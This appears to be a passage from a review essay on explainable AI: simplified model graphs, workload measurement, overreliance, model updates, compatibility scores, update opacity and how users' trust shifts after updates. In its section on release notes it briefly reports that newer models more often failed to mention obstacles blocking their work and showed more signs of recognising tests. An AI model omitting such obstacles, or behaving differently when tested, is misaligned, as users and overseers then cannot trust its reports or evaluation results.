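They started with two ways of showing a model. A generalised additive model has a separate curve for each feature, so the predicted price can rise and then fall as the feature increases. A sparse linear model has one bar per feature, which stands for a single fixed weight, and leaves out the less important features. COGAM combines the two. It removes weak features, turns nearly straight curves into bars and smooths the remaining curves. The smoothing comes from choosing the curves *f*ᵢ that minimise

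Σ (*y* − Σ *f*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ))² + λ Σ ∫ *f*ᵢ″(*t*)² d*t*

The first part is the error in predicting the actual prices *y*. The second part measures how much the curves bend, and a higher λ gives smoother curves that fit the prices less well.

A straight-line approximation can hide a factor's effect. Suppose a model's predicted price falls by £40,000 over a house's first 50 years, then rises by £40,000 over the next 50 as the house becomes a period property. If the data contain equal numbers of houses of every age, the best straight line through this V-shaped curve is flat. A bar chart based on that line would show no effect of age, even though the model predicts £40,000 less for a 50-year-old house than for a new one.

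To measure workload, Abdul and colleagues divided each curve into "visual chunks" at its peaks and troughs, so a curve with three turning points has four chunks. They then timed 305 people as they studied and memorised different sets of graphs, and estimated that

log(reading time) = 0.039*C* + 0.071*L* + 0.048*B* + other terms

where *C* is the number of chunks in curves, *L* the number of straight lines drawn as separate graphs, and *B* the number of bars. By this estimate, a bar costs about a third less than a separate graph of the same straight line. The formula is a rough guide, since the full statistical model explained only about a third of the variation in reading time. When the researchers counted curved graphs and chunks separately, extra graphs lengthened reading time, but extra chunks slightly shortened it. How many graphs people have to read may therefore matter more than how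 complicated each one is.

In the main experiment, with nearly 400 people, participants read COGAM's graphs faster than the full set of curves and remembered them better. COGAM did about as well as the bars on both measures. But the simpler graphs were less useful when people had to work out how much a price would change if one feature changed. Participants did this best with the full curves, worst with the bars, and in between with COGAM.

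Simplifying the curves reduces accuracy more on some datasets than on others. In simulations on four datasets, the researchers found two for which some versions of COGAM were about as accurate as the full curves and about as easy to read as the bars. For another, they had to give up accuracy to reduce workload. Accuracy here means how well the curves predict real outcomes such as house prices, not their fidelity to another model. But a developer who used such curves to imitate a black box would face a similar choice, because flattening a curve that matched the model would make the explanation less faithful.

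### What a workload rating can miss

Participants in the COGAM experiment rated their mental effort at 5.77 out of 7 on average. Their ratings did not differ significantly between the three types of graph, although their reading times and memory differed. Each participant saw only one type, so they could not compare it with the others.

*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose and colleagues, 2026) provides a stronger example. Twenty computer science students read six short programs, three of them with the chatbot Gemini. A small motor on the shoulder or arm vibrated every three to five seconds, and the students pressed a button on a finger as soon as they felt it. Reaction times, which lengthen as mental load rises, were 11.2% longer with the chatbot, but the students' ratings of their workload did not change. Their reactions were still 6.9% slower during the quizzes on the programs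 they had read with the chatbot, even though they could no longer use it.

White and colleagues conclude that the students did not notice the extra effort. The questionnaire may instead have been less sensitive, since each student filled it in once per program but reacted to the motor many times. With only 20 people, a modest change in the ratings could easily go undetected. The researchers excluded reactions recorded while students were typing, but part of the load may still have come from deciding what to ask the code-explaining chatbot, which someone reading a ready-made explanation of a loan decision would not have to do.

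Effort may also move from one part of the task to another. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) hypothesizes that AI help makes finding a solution less effortful and checking it more effortful. If both happened, an overall workload rating might stay the same. Eye tracking can help locate the effort. *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (2026) explains that wider pupils indicate more mental effort, longer fixations suggest difficulty with whatever the person is looking at, and more frequent eye movements suggest searching or rereading. In the nurse scheduling study, eye tracking showed that explanations drew attention away from the shift plan, which a questionnaire would have missed.

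Even when a workload rating is accurate, a low score can mean either that an explanation made the task easier or that people accepted the advice without reading the explanation. Most participants in the experiment on student dropouts missed an instruction hidden in an explanation, and unread text adds almost nothing to workload. Researchers can tell these cases apart by recording whether people look at the explanation and how often they follow wrong advice.

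| What the person does | Effort | Attention to the explanation | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the explanation to check the advice easily | Low | Yes | Rarely |
| Accepts the advice without reading | Low | Little | Often |
| Ignores the explanation and solves the task | As high as without it | Little | Rarely, if good at the task |
| Reads the explanation but can't use it | High | Yes | Often |

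A designer who aimed only for low workload ratings could encourage people to accept advice without reading it. Some designs deliberately require more effort to prevent this.

### Does a high workload cause overreliance?

The cost-benefit account gives good reason to expect people to follow more wrong advice under time pressure. It holds that people stop checking advice once checking takes more effort than it is worth to them. Suppose checking is worth 10 cents to someone and normally takes 8 cents' worth of effort. If a deadline doubles that effort, we would expect them to stop checking.

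But a high workload could also make people rely on the AI less, since an overloaded person may ignore it as one more thing to deal with. The earlier studies in Herm's review suggested that a high workload slightly reduces trust and confidence. Rezaeian and colleagues also cite research in which clinicians with a higher workload were less willing to use a tool that advises on blood transfusions.

A correlation between workload and reliance doesn't show whether a high workload makes people rely on an AI, because reliance also affects workload. If accepting an answer takes 10 units of effort and checking it takes 40, someone who accepts all 20 answers in an experiment uses 200 units, while someone who checks them all uses 800. The person who relies on the AI most will then report the lowest workload, even if a high workload usually makes people stop checking.

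The maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues come closer to testing cause and effect. Because the researchers decided who got a drawn route and who got written directions, the results are good evidence that people check less when an explanation is harder to use. But the effort of using an explanation is only one source of workload, and the comparison doesn't show how people treat explanations when they are busy with something else. To test that, researchers would have to give some participants a deadline or a second task, such as remembering a list of numbers, and keep the advice and explanations the same for everyone.

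Workload is not the only influence on whether people rely on the AI. In the Mars experiment, explanations and information about conditions raised mental demand by similar amounts, but people who saw only the explanation were slightly more likely to switch to the AI's verdict. Among the clinicians who diagnosed ultrasound images, overreliance was associated with high confidence scores from the AI.

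Workload may also change when a new version replaces the model and users have to check whether what they learned still applies. Healthcare workers faced a similar situation in the study by Bhattacharya and colleagues, where the system retrained the model and updated the explanations each time they changed the training data. One participant could see that the accuracy and the explanations had changed but could not understand why. Participants rated their workload only once, after the whole task, so the study did not measure whether it rose after each new version. The experiments with X-rays, eggs, Mars landings and ultrasound images did not replace the model partway through.

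## What does a model update do to users' expectations and to earlier explanations?

People who work with an AI system for months learn where it fails, even if nobody explains it to them. A doctor may notice that a program is usually right about elderly patients and often wrong about younger ones, and start checking only its advice on the younger ones. These expectations are part of the doctor's mental model of the program. The model can be useful even if the doctor doesn't know how the program works, but it describes the version the doctor has used. When developers replace that version, the mental model and the explanations the doctor has read may both be out of date.

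### How a better model can lead to worse decisions

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an AI that predicts which patients will be readmitted to hospital. A doctor uses the predictions to decide who should join a costly support programme. The AI is 95% accurate, and after a year the doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes new mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know about these mistakes and may act on them.

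An example with invented numbers shows how this could do harm. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are elderly. The old version makes 50 mistakes, all on younger patients, and the doctor catches them all by reviewing the younger patients carefully. The new version makes only 20 mistakes, but 15 are on elderly patients. If the doctor still reviews only the younger patients, wrong decisions rise from zero to 15, even though the AI makes 30 fewer mistakes.

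Bansal and colleagues tested whether this happens with a game in which online workers decided whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. The right answers were random, so workers couldn't get better at the task itself and could only learn when to believe Marvin. Accepting its answer earned them 4 cents if it was right and lost them 16 cents if it was wrong. They could also get a perfect answer by giving up any reward for that object. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so accepting every answer earned nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0). To make money, workers had to find a pattern in Marvin's mistakes, for example that it was wrong about blue squares.

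Halfway through the 150 objects, the researchers replaced Marvin with a version that was right 85% of the time. For one group of workers, the new version had the same pattern of mistakes. For another, it failed only on a narrower set of objects, such as small blue squares, so it made no new mistakes. For a third, it failed on objects that the old version had got right. Workers did better than they would have done with the old Marvin if the update brought no new mistakes, but worse if it did, because they had to learn a new pattern.

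The payment rules show how much someone could lose by not noticing the change. The table gives average earnings per object, assuming that Marvin's mistakes follow a fixed pattern and that the new mistakes in the last column don't overlap with the old ones.

| What the worker does | Before the update | After an update with no new mistakes | After an update with only new mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
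| Knows where the current version fails | 3.2 cents | 3.4 cents | 3.4 cents |
| Goes by where the old version failed | 3.2 cents | 3.2 cents | 0.2 cents |
| Accepts everything | 0 cents | 1.0 cent | 1.0 cent |

A worker who had learned the old pattern perfectly and kept following it would end up earning less than one who had learned nothing and accepted every answer. An update that adds no new mistakes is safer because it can't hurt people who fail to notice it.

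The effect could be smaller or larger in a hospital than in the game. Doctors have their own opinions about patients, which could help them catch some of the AI's new mistakes. But they could take much longer to relearn where the AI fails, because they may wait weeks to learn whether a patient has returned, while the workers in the game found out after every object whether they had been right.

### The compatibility score

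Software engineers call an update backward compatible if older software still works with it. Bansal and colleagues adapt the idea to AI models with a compatibility score:

*C* = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right

The patients in the invented example divide as follows.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 935 | 15 | 950 |
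| Old version wrong | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Total | 980 | 20 | 1,000 |

The score is high, at 935/950 (98.4%), but three quarters of the new version's mistakes are on cases the old version got right, so the doctor has had no chance to learn about them.

The score is high mainly because both versions are accurate. Even if all 20 mistakes were new, the score would be 930/950, or 97.9%. It is 0 only if the new version fails on every case the old one got right, although Bansal and colleagues write that it is 0 if all the errors are new. For very accurate models, the number of new mistakes is more informative than the score.

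The score also doesn't reflect whether a particular user would catch the new mistakes. If all 15 were on younger patients, the score would still be 98.4%, even though the doctor would catch them. Bansal and colleagues therefore define a second, user-specific kind of compatibility. An update is "locally compatible" with someone's mental model if the new version is right in every case where that person trusts the AI and the old version was right. Developers with many users can seldom track when each one trusts the AI, so the general score is more practical for them.

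To see how compatible ordinary retraining is, the researchers trained models on 200 past cases and their replacements on 5,000. They used a neural network and logistic regression, which is based on a weighted sum of the inputs. AUC here measures how well a model's risk scores separate people who reoffended, died or defaulted from people who did not.

| Prediction | Logistic regression: AUC, old to new | Compatibility | Neural network: AUC, old to new | Compatibility |
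|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | 0.68 to 0.72 | 72% | 0.59 to 0.73 | 53% |
| Failure to repay credit | 0.72 to 0.77 | 66% | 0.70 to 0.80 | 63% |
| Death in hospital | 0.68 to 0.77 | 40% | 0.71 to 0.84 | 76% |

Every replacement performed better than the model before it, yet each failed on at least 24% of the cases its predecessor had got right. The replacements used 25 times as much data as their predecessors, which few real updates do, so their compatibility scores may be lower than usual. Even so, a model can perform better than its predecessor without being compatible with it.

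### Training for compatibility

Ordinary training penalises a mistake in the same way whether or not the old version made it. Bansal and colleagues add an extra penalty for new mistakes:

*L*꜀ = *L* + λ · *D*

*L* is the usual penalty for inaccurate predictions. *D* is the same penalty, applied only to cases the old version got right, and λ sets how much *D* counts. If λ is 1, an error on one of those cases adds twice as much to the total penalty as the same error elsewhere.

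The researchers also tried training the new version to imitate the old one's probabilities, either in all cases or only where the old version was right. Both methods gave a worse combination of performance and compatibility on all three datasets. Imitating the old version in all cases copies its mistakes, and even where it was right, its probabilities were less reliable than those a better model could produce.

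With the extra penalty for new mistakes, developers could usually gain some compatibility while losing almost no performance. Beyond a certain point, more compatibility made predictions noticeably worse. In the hospital example, a developer might have to choose between the version with 20 mistakes and one with 30, none of them new. The second would be better for the doctor who reviews every younger patient and catches the mistakes there, but a colleague who accepts all the AI's advice would make ten more wrong decisions with it.

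### Explanations can go out of date even when predictions don't

A perfect compatibility score doesn't guarantee that earlier explanations still hold. Suppose income and savings rise together so closely in a bank's records that either predicts repayment equally well. One version of the bank's model uses only income, and a retrained version uses only savings. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) cites research showing that changing only the order of the training data can produce a substantially different model, so a change like this can happen without any new information about borrowers.

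Suppose the weight is 0.2 in each version and an applicant is one unit above average on both features. Both versions predict a score 0.2 above average. With SHAP's default treatment of related features, the first version's chart attributes all 0.2 to income and the second's attributes all 0.2 to savings. The two versions are equally accurate and 100% compatible, but a loan officer who had learned from hundreds of charts to check income first would now be checking the wrong feature. This is the reverse of the earlier loan example, in which two different models had identical explanations.

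The difference matters for unusual applicants, such as someone with a high income and no savings. The first version would rate this person highly and the second would not. The records include few such people, so the bank's tests would hardly reveal the change.

Counterfactual explanations can go out of date in a more costly way, because people act on them. Hatherley quotes a well-known example from Wachter and colleagues (2017), in which a bank tells an applicant with an income of £30,000 that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. Suppose the applicant has £10,000 in savings and the bank's rule, in thousands of pounds, is to approve anyone for whom

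income + 0.5 × savings ≥ 50

The advice is correct, since 45 + 5 = 50. The applicant finds a better job, reaches £45,000 and applies again a year later. Meanwhile, the bank has retrained its model, and the rule is now

0.8 × income + savings ≥ 50

The applicant's total is now 36 + 10 = 46, so the bank refuses again. An income of £50,000 or another £4,000 in savings would now be enough, and the savings might have been easier to get than a better job.

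This kind of advice is especially fragile because it usually describes the smallest change that would alter the decision. Anyone who follows it exactly only just qualifies, so even a slight change to the model can reverse the result. Advice with a margin, such as aiming for £50,000, would stay valid through more updates but would ask some people to do more than they needed to. The bank may have had good reasons for the new rule, and the original advice was faithful to the model at the time. It failed because the applicant assumed it would still apply after the model was updated.

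These two examples show only that explanations and advice can go out of date. How often they do depends on how much the models change and how many people fall near the border.

### Update opacity

The philosopher Hatherley argues that updates make AI systems hard to understand in a distinctive way. Developers update models partly because of dataset shift, in which the cases a model is given no longer resemble its training data. A hospital may change its record-keeping software, wealthier people may move into its area, or a celebrity's illness may prompt many more people to ask for a test. Retraining can restore accuracy, but a doctor who enters the same symptoms for two similar patients, one before the update and one after, may get two different diagnoses. Two hospitals that retrain their copies of the system separately may also get different diagnoses for such patients on the same day.

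When an update changes an AI's diagnosis, the new one isn't necessarily better, since adding training data sometimes makes a model less accurate. A doctor who already has to weigh the AI's opinion against their own must also decide which version to believe. Hatherley calls this difficulty "update opacity", which occurs when experts who inspect a system can't explain why the current version gives a different output from the previous version for the same input. The more familiar problem, "inference opacity", is being unable to explain why a model gives a particular output.

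Update opacity is arguably a consequence of ordinary opacity, since anyone who fully understood both versions would understand how they differ. Hatherley partly accepts this, classing update opacity as a subtype of inference opacity. But the distinction is useful in practice, because a doctor can't learn what has changed from a good explanation of the current version alone. Hatherley expects update opacity to slow people's relearning and to make some of them defer to the new version because they are mentally exhausted or assume that newer means better. The game with Marvin supports the claim that updates can disrupt decisions, but the slower relearning and the deference are still predictions.

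One objection is that specialists also change their minds, and medical guidelines change without every doctor knowing why. Hatherley replies that a specialist can answer questions about the change, that small updates can alter an AI's behaviour more drastically, and that one system may affect millions of decisions at once. The first reply is weaker for language models, which can also answer questions. But a model's explanation of its answer may not reflect how it produced that answer, and the current version has no obvious access to the reasons an earlier one answered differently.

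### Remedies and their limits

Hatherley concludes that standard post-hoc explanations can't reduce update opacity because they describe only the current version. That seems too strong, since a user can compare the old and new versions' explanations of a case if the developer keeps the old version. Hatherley's proposed "bi-factual explanations" would address the change more directly, for example by explaining why the system diagnosed one condition last month and another today from the same symptoms.

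Hatherley's main worry is that such explanations would also be approximate, and comparing approximations can make the problem worse. Suppose the SHAP score for an applicant's salary falls from 0.12 to 0.07 after an update, and sampling makes each score uncertain by 0.03 either way. The true change could be between a fall of 0.11 and a rise of 0.01, so a user could read that salary now counts for less when it actually counts for slightly more. Users would also have more to read.

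Another proposal is to give users an "update card" after each change, with new accuracy figures, known limitations and differences in the training data. This builds on model cards, short documents that report how well a model performs for different groups of people. Developers often fail to revise model cards when they update a model. Even a careful update card would describe the system in general, which may not help a doctor decide about one patient. Writing a card each time would also be impractical if the model changed every other day.

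Testing the new version thoroughly can show that it is more accurate, but not that doctors will make better decisions with it. Training for compatibility addresses that problem more directly, but it limits how much the model can improve. It also requires knowing which answers are right, and Hatherley notes that doctors have no universally agreed test for sepsis.

Bansal and colleagues consider teaching users about the new version, for example by explaining how it differs from the old one. They see three obstacles: learning about frequent updates would take too much of people's time, a single update may change the model's behaviour in many places, and it is often impossible to summarise the changes in terms people understand. They regard compatibility and teaching as complementary, since a more compatible update leaves people with less to relearn.

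Hatherley thinks that interpretable models may often be the best choice for important decisions until better remedies exist. If a price model's weight for a bathroom changes from $350,000 to $300,000, anyone can see the change, but they may still not know where the new version will fail. Hatherley cites the apartment-price experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues as evidence that post-hoc explanations make people overconfident. Since those participants saw the model's actual weights, the finding counts against relying on interpretable models as much as against post-hoc explanations.

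### Release notes as explanations of change

Many users of commercial AI systems learn what an update changed from the developer's announcement, if they learn it at all. These announcements summarise the difference between two large models in a few pages, so they are approximate explanations too. For example, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) presents the two models mainly as better and more efficient at professional work. It also reports that they scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended, and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

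The result about obstacles can correct a user's mental model. Someone who often asked GPT-6 Astra to summarise a folder of reports might have come to assume that a summary with no mention of problems was based on all of them. That assumption is less safe with the new models. According to OpenAI, extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions, so what people learn from using the models in Codex may not apply elsewhere.

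If a model's average accuracy stays the same after an update, that doesn't mean users can keep their old expectations, because the new version may make different mistakes. Suppose the old and new versions each get 950 of 1,000 test cases right, but none of their 50 mistakes overlap. The new version would then get right only 900 of the 950 cases the old one got right, a compatibility of 94.7%, and all 50 of its mistakes would be unfamiliar to users.

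Test results may also be a poor guide to how a model behaves in ordinary use. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's system card for the models, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than its predecessor did. Mowshowitz expects such tests to become more misleading over time, and therefore treats scores similar to the predecessor's as a sign of regression. This is one commentator's judgement, but a model that recognises tests could behave differently in them, which would make the release notes a less faithful account of the model even if every reported score were correct.

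The version people try may also differ from the one the notes describe. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that early testers of the new models complained of unproductive loops, tasks that ended too soon and confusing responses, despite strong benchmark results. OpenAI believes some reviewers missed its last-minute improvements. If so, their first impressions were partly out of date when the models launched.

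Neither Bansal and colleagues nor Hatherley tested how users read notes like these. The game with Marvin compared updates, not ways of announcing them, and Hatherley's doubts about update cards are based on argument. A direct test could give everyone the same update but only some people the notes, then count how often each group accepted the mistakes the update introduced and how often each group rejected the new version's right answers. The test would need the second count because a general warning could make people suspicious of every answer.

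## How do people react when the explanations change after an update?

An update can change an AI's explanations even when its advice stays the same, as with the bank model that switched from income to savings. In *Watch Out for Updates*, Wang and Yin (2023) tested how such a change affects trust, and saw reasons it could fall or rise. New explanations can contradict what people have learned about the AI, which could make them uneasy and less trusting. But people who expect updates to improve the AI might take very different explanations as a sign of a big improvement, and trust it more.

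### Same predictions, different reasons

In one of the experiments, participants judged whether each of 30 mushrooms was poisonous. They saw five features of each mushroom, such as cap texture and gill spacing. They gave an answer, saw an AI's prediction and then gave a final answer. To explain the prediction, the screen highlighted the two features whose SHAP scores most supported it.

The first 15 mushrooms let participants learn how the AI worked. Wang and Yin chose them so that every explanation followed one of three patterns, such as a smooth cap and closely spaced gills pointing to "poisonous". The researchers then told everyone that the model was being updated. While they waited, participants answered a question about each pattern and rated their trust in the AI and their satisfaction with it from 1 to 7.

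Each participant judged the remaining 15 mushrooms with the help of one of three models, each retrained on a different sample of mushrooms. One sample contained mostly mushrooms with smooth caps, so the model trained on it learned little from cap texture and seldom highlighted that feature. All the models, old and new, made the same prediction about each of these 15 mushrooms, so only the highlighted features differed between groups.

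Wang and Yin measured how much the explanations had changed using feature agreement, the share of highlighted features that two explanations have in common. Krishna and colleagues had introduced this measure in their study of conflicting explanations. If the old model would have highlighted cap texture and gill spacing, and the new one highlights habitat and gill spacing, feature agreement is 1/2. The three new models had average scores of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.1.

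Most people know too little about mushrooms to say whether habitat is a better reason than cap texture, so Wang and Yin ran two more experiments on predicting whether borrowers would default on a loan. In a pilot study, 184 people had rated the loan amount, income and credit score as the most relevant facts, and the borrower's home state, the month of the loan and the month when the borrower first opened a credit account as the least relevant. In one loan experiment, the update replaced irrelevant features with relevant ones ("the sensible update"). In the other, it did the reverse ("the odd update"). The table shows what the AI highlighted for one borrower in each experiment. The AI expected both borrowers to default.

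| | Sensible update | Odd update |
|---|---|---|
| Old model would have highlighted | Lives in Alabama, loan issued in June | Fair credit score, income under $40,000 |
| New model, high similarity | Lives in Alabama, loan issued in June | Fair credit score, income under $40,000 |
| New model, medium similarity | Fair credit score, loan issued in June | Fair credit score, loan issued in June |
| New model, low similarity | Fair credit score, income under $40,000 | Lives in Alabama, loan issued in June |

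### Satisfaction changed, but reliance did not

The next table compares people whose explanations changed most with people whose explanations stayed the same. Each number is the difference between the two groups' changes in ratings after the update, in standard deviations. "Understood" means someone had correctly answered all three questions about the old model's patterns.

| | Mushrooms | Loans, sensible update | Loans, odd update |
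|---|---|---|---|
| Participants with valid data | 361 | 394 | 412 |
| How often final answers matched the AI's | No reliable change | No reliable change | No reliable change |
| Stated trust, everyone | No reliable change | +0.27 (borderline) | −0.20 (borderline) |
| Stated trust, people who understood | No reliable change | +0.52 | −0.52 |
| Satisfaction, everyone | No reliable change | +0.38 | −0.39 |
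| Satisfaction, people who understood | No reliable change | +0.69 | −0.61 |

If the ratings follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.38 puts the average person in one group above about 65% of the other group. People were therefore noticeably more satisfied when the new explanations fitted common sense better, and less satisfied when they fitted it worse, although the AI's advice was the same. Nourani and colleagues found something similar with a single model, when odd boxes on photographs of cats and dogs lowered people's expectations. Wang and Yin had also considered that people might take an odd new explanation as a sign that the AI had discovered something they didn't know, but they found no evidence of this in the ratings.

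Fewer than 30% of participants in each experiment had understood the old model by this measure, even though the researchers had built all 15 tasks around three patterns. The other participants did not reliably report more change when the explanations changed more. This makes sense, because a new explanation can contradict people's expectations only if they remember the old explanations. Participants had answered the questions before the explanations changed, so the change could not have affected who counted as having understood. But each new model had only 30 to 40 participants who had understood the old model, so the larger effects in the table are imprecise.

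The lack of change in reliance is also less informative than it looks, because Wang and Yin measured reliance as agreement with the AI. They had recorded people's first answers, so they could compare agreement with how often people switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing with it. Changes in the two measures had correlations of 0.63 to 0.69, which the researchers consider high, but a correlation of that size means that one accounts for less than half of the variation in the other.

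Neither measure separates the AI's right predictions from its wrong ones. The experiments therefore give no evidence on whether new explanations affected overreliance.

### Why would a bigger change suggest a better model?

At the end, participants rated how much they agreed with two statements: that the updated model used very different features, and that it seemed more accurate. In both the mushroom and loan experiments, people who agreed more with the first statement also agreed more with the second.

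Wang and Yin used path analysis, a statistical method that estimates a chain of relationships, to examine how this might affect trust. They included only the people who had understood the old model: 98 in the mushroom experiment, 112 for the sensible update and 120 for the odd one. The chain for mushrooms has three links:

1. People whose explanations changed most noticed more change.
2. People who noticed more change believed more strongly that accuracy had improved.
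3. People who believed this increased their trust and satisfaction more, and also followed the AI's advice more.

All three links were statistically significant, yet changing the explanations had no detectable effect on trust overall. Wang and Yin suspect that another, unmeasured reaction pushed trust down and cancelled out the effect. A simpler possibility is that the effect was too small to detect. The effect of a chain is the product of its links, so if the links had strengths of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.4 (invented numbers), the effect on trust would be about 0.05 standard deviations. That is well within the margin of error, which is roughly 0.25 either way with about 120 people for each new model.

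For loans, the analysis also links trust to how well the explanations fitted people's own knowledge. This fit was more strongly linked to stated trust and satisfaction than beliefs about accuracy were, and of the two, only fit was linked to following the AI's advice. With the sensible update, both raised trust. With the odd update, noticing a change made the AI seem more accurate but its explanations less reasonable. The second effect was larger, so trust fell.

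Explanations that conflicted with common sense after an update also affected people's beliefs about the model's accuracy, but sensible explanations did not. Wang and Yin suggest that people expect an updated model to use sensible information, so they don't think more highly of it when it does, but are surprised when it starts citing the borrower's home state.

They conjecture that two beliefs explain the link between change and accuracy. People may use the difference between old and new explanations as a rough guide to how much the model's accuracy has changed. People may also assume that any change is for the better, because companies advertise new versions of products as improvements. Together, these beliefs would make very different explanations look like evidence of a big improvement.

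The belief that the AI had improved was correct, since the AI was right on 10 of the first 15 tasks and 12 of the last 15. But these scores were the same for every group, so people who noticed more change had no better reason to think the AI had improved. They were also never told whether any answer was right, and might have relied less on the explanations if they could have seen the AI's results.

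The ratings could be related for other reasons too. Wang and Yin randomly assigned the explanations, but not what people noticed or believed. Some people tend to agree with any statement in a questionnaire, so they would rate both the change and the improvement highly. Others may have thought the AI had improved and inferred that it must be using different features.

A direct test of the conjecture would need a group that hears nothing about an update. In each experiment, one group heard about an update but saw the same highlighted features that the old model would have given. Comparing this group's trust with that of a group that saw the same explanations without the announcement would have shown the effect of the announcement alone.

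### When ignoring a new explanation would be a mistake

Wang and Yin kept the predictions the same to isolate the effect of the explanations, which also made it harmless to ignore the explanations. A model trained mostly on smooth-capped mushrooms may judge other mushrooms very differently from the old model, and the missing highlights on cap texture are a clue. But the study used only mushrooms on which the models agreed. After a real update, someone who missed such a clue might also miss new errors, like the workers in the game with Marvin who had to learn a new pattern of mistakes.

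Wang and Yin made the changes in explanations unusually obvious, so they regard the effects they found as upper limits. If such obvious changes did not affect how often people followed advice, they argue, subtler ones probably wouldn't either. This is plausible when an update changes only the explanations. But if a loan officer sees an unfamiliar reason next to an unexpected refusal, the two together might cause more doubt than either would alone. Wang and Yin also warn that their results may not apply to experts or high-stakes decisions.

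All the participants saw explanations, so we don't know whether people cope with an update better with explanations or without them. Without explanations, people would see nothing that contradicted what they had learned about the AI's reasons, but they would also have one less way to notice that the model had changed. The researchers also did not measure mental workload. People may have followed the AI as often as before because they adapted easily to the new explanations, or because they had stopped reading them. Measuring effort and attention would have helped show which was true, and would have tested Hatherley's prediction that updates exhaust people.

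### Announcing an update after an AI has failed

Companies often announce an update because the previous version made mistakes. Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024), in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, compared announcing an update with other ways of regaining trust. They had 300 people judge a simulated AI's answers, half of them about shapes and half about animals. Some items were familiar, such as circles and cats, so people could easily tell whether the AI was right. Others were shapes invented for the study or little-known animals such as the markhor.

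The AI was right 80% of the time in the first ten trials, 20% in the next ten and 80% in the last ten. Before the last ten, some participants saw a message from the AI, which was either an apology, a denial of responsibility, a promise to do better or a notice that its underlying model had been updated. The others saw no message.

During the run of bad answers, average trust on a 1-to-7 scale fell from 3.94 to 3.20 for shapes and from 4.42 to 3.72 for animals. After the last ten trials, people told about an update rated their trust about 0.7 points higher than people who saw no message, and above the average from before the failures. An apology was the next most effective message. A promise worked no better than no message, and a denial had the worst result.

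The AI was equally accurate for everyone in the last ten trials, so its performance can't explain the differences between messages. Pareek and colleagues suggest that the announcement let people attribute the errors to a faulty model that was now gone. If a new model really had replaced the old one, people would be right to disregard the old one's failures and return to their original level of trust. A higher level wouldn't be justified, because the AI was only as accurate as it had been at the start.

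The researchers staged the update by programming the AI to give more right answers after the announcement. A company could make the same announcement without changing anything. Some participants said the announcement restored their trust only because the AI then did better. Since the AI improved after every announcement, the experiment doesn't show how long the extra trust would last if the errors continued. The announcement also came with a six-second pause to make the update seem real, which may have added to its effect.

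Pareek and colleagues compared the messages only by questionnaire, so this is evidence about stated trust. They also recorded whether people accepted individual answers, but used this to study a different question. Acceptance depended on the AI's latest performance. When the AI had just named a familiar item correctly, the odds that people would accept its next answer about an unfamiliar one were about 1.6 times as high. People who heard about the update may therefore have felt more trust without accepting more answers, much as satisfaction changed in the loan experiments but reliance did not. The AI in this study gave no explanations.

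### Can people tell whether an update helped?

In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), 280 people trained a program that moved around a board, collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava. They corrected its moves, and the system then offered a new version that better matched their corrections. The researchers had told everyone that an update could make the program worse. Most participants could compare the two versions and choose which to keep.

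Some participants saw both versions play on the board they had just corrected. When the new version was no better overall, they correctly rejected it only 42.0% of the time. Solomon and colleagues see this as a tendency to assume that feedback always helps. But the comparison itself may have misled people who were following the evidence they had, because a version can do better on one board and worse on the 18 boards that the researchers used to score it. Among participants who got every update automatically, the new version did better on the corrected board 74% of the time, but better across all the boards only 65% of the time. When other participants saw a board chosen to bring out the differences between the versions, they correctly rejected updates that were no better overall 72.7% of the time.

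People may also fail to notice an unannounced update. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025), in *What Lies Beneath?*, asked 252 people to look for matches to American Civil War portraits. Each person did eight searches, each using one of two face-recognition models chosen at random. The older model returned an average of 378 results and the newer one 20. After every search but the first, participants said whether they thought the model was the same as in the previous search.

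Participants correctly judged whether the model had changed 48.9% of the time, about as often as by guessing. They reported a change in 57.0% of the cases where the model had changed and in 61.6% of the cases where it hadn't. Nearly every search was for a new portrait, which also altered the results and may have hidden the difference between the models. Believing that the model had changed made little difference to what participants did. They scrolled through about two more results, but did not compare significantly more photographs or spend more time.

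Mohanty and colleagues also asked ten regular users of a photo-identification website to keep diaries while they switched between the same two models. The users knew which model was new but not how it differed. Most preferred the new one, but they formed conflicting theories about it. Some thought it was better at matching eyes and ears, while another suspected it could read writing in the photographs. One thought it was faster, although both models took the same time. Explanations might have corrected some of these guesses, but neither study showed users any.

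### The evidence is thin

Wang and Yin's study appears to be the only one to vary how much an AI's explanations change between versions and measure how users respond. It covered 1,167 online workers and two kinds of task, in sessions that typically lasted about 12 minutes. People who have used a system for months may know its explanations much better and could react more strongly when the explanations change.

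There seem to be no similar experiments on language models, whose explanations are harder to compare across versions. The old model in the mushroom experiment always highlighted the same two features for the same mushroom. A chatbot can word its reasons differently each time someone asks the same question, even when the model has not changed. Users might therefore miss a real change because they are used to variation, or mistake ordinary variation for an update. An experiment would need to show people several explanations from each version, so that they could learn how much the old model's explanations varied before the update.

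## Which designs bring trust closer to accuracy?

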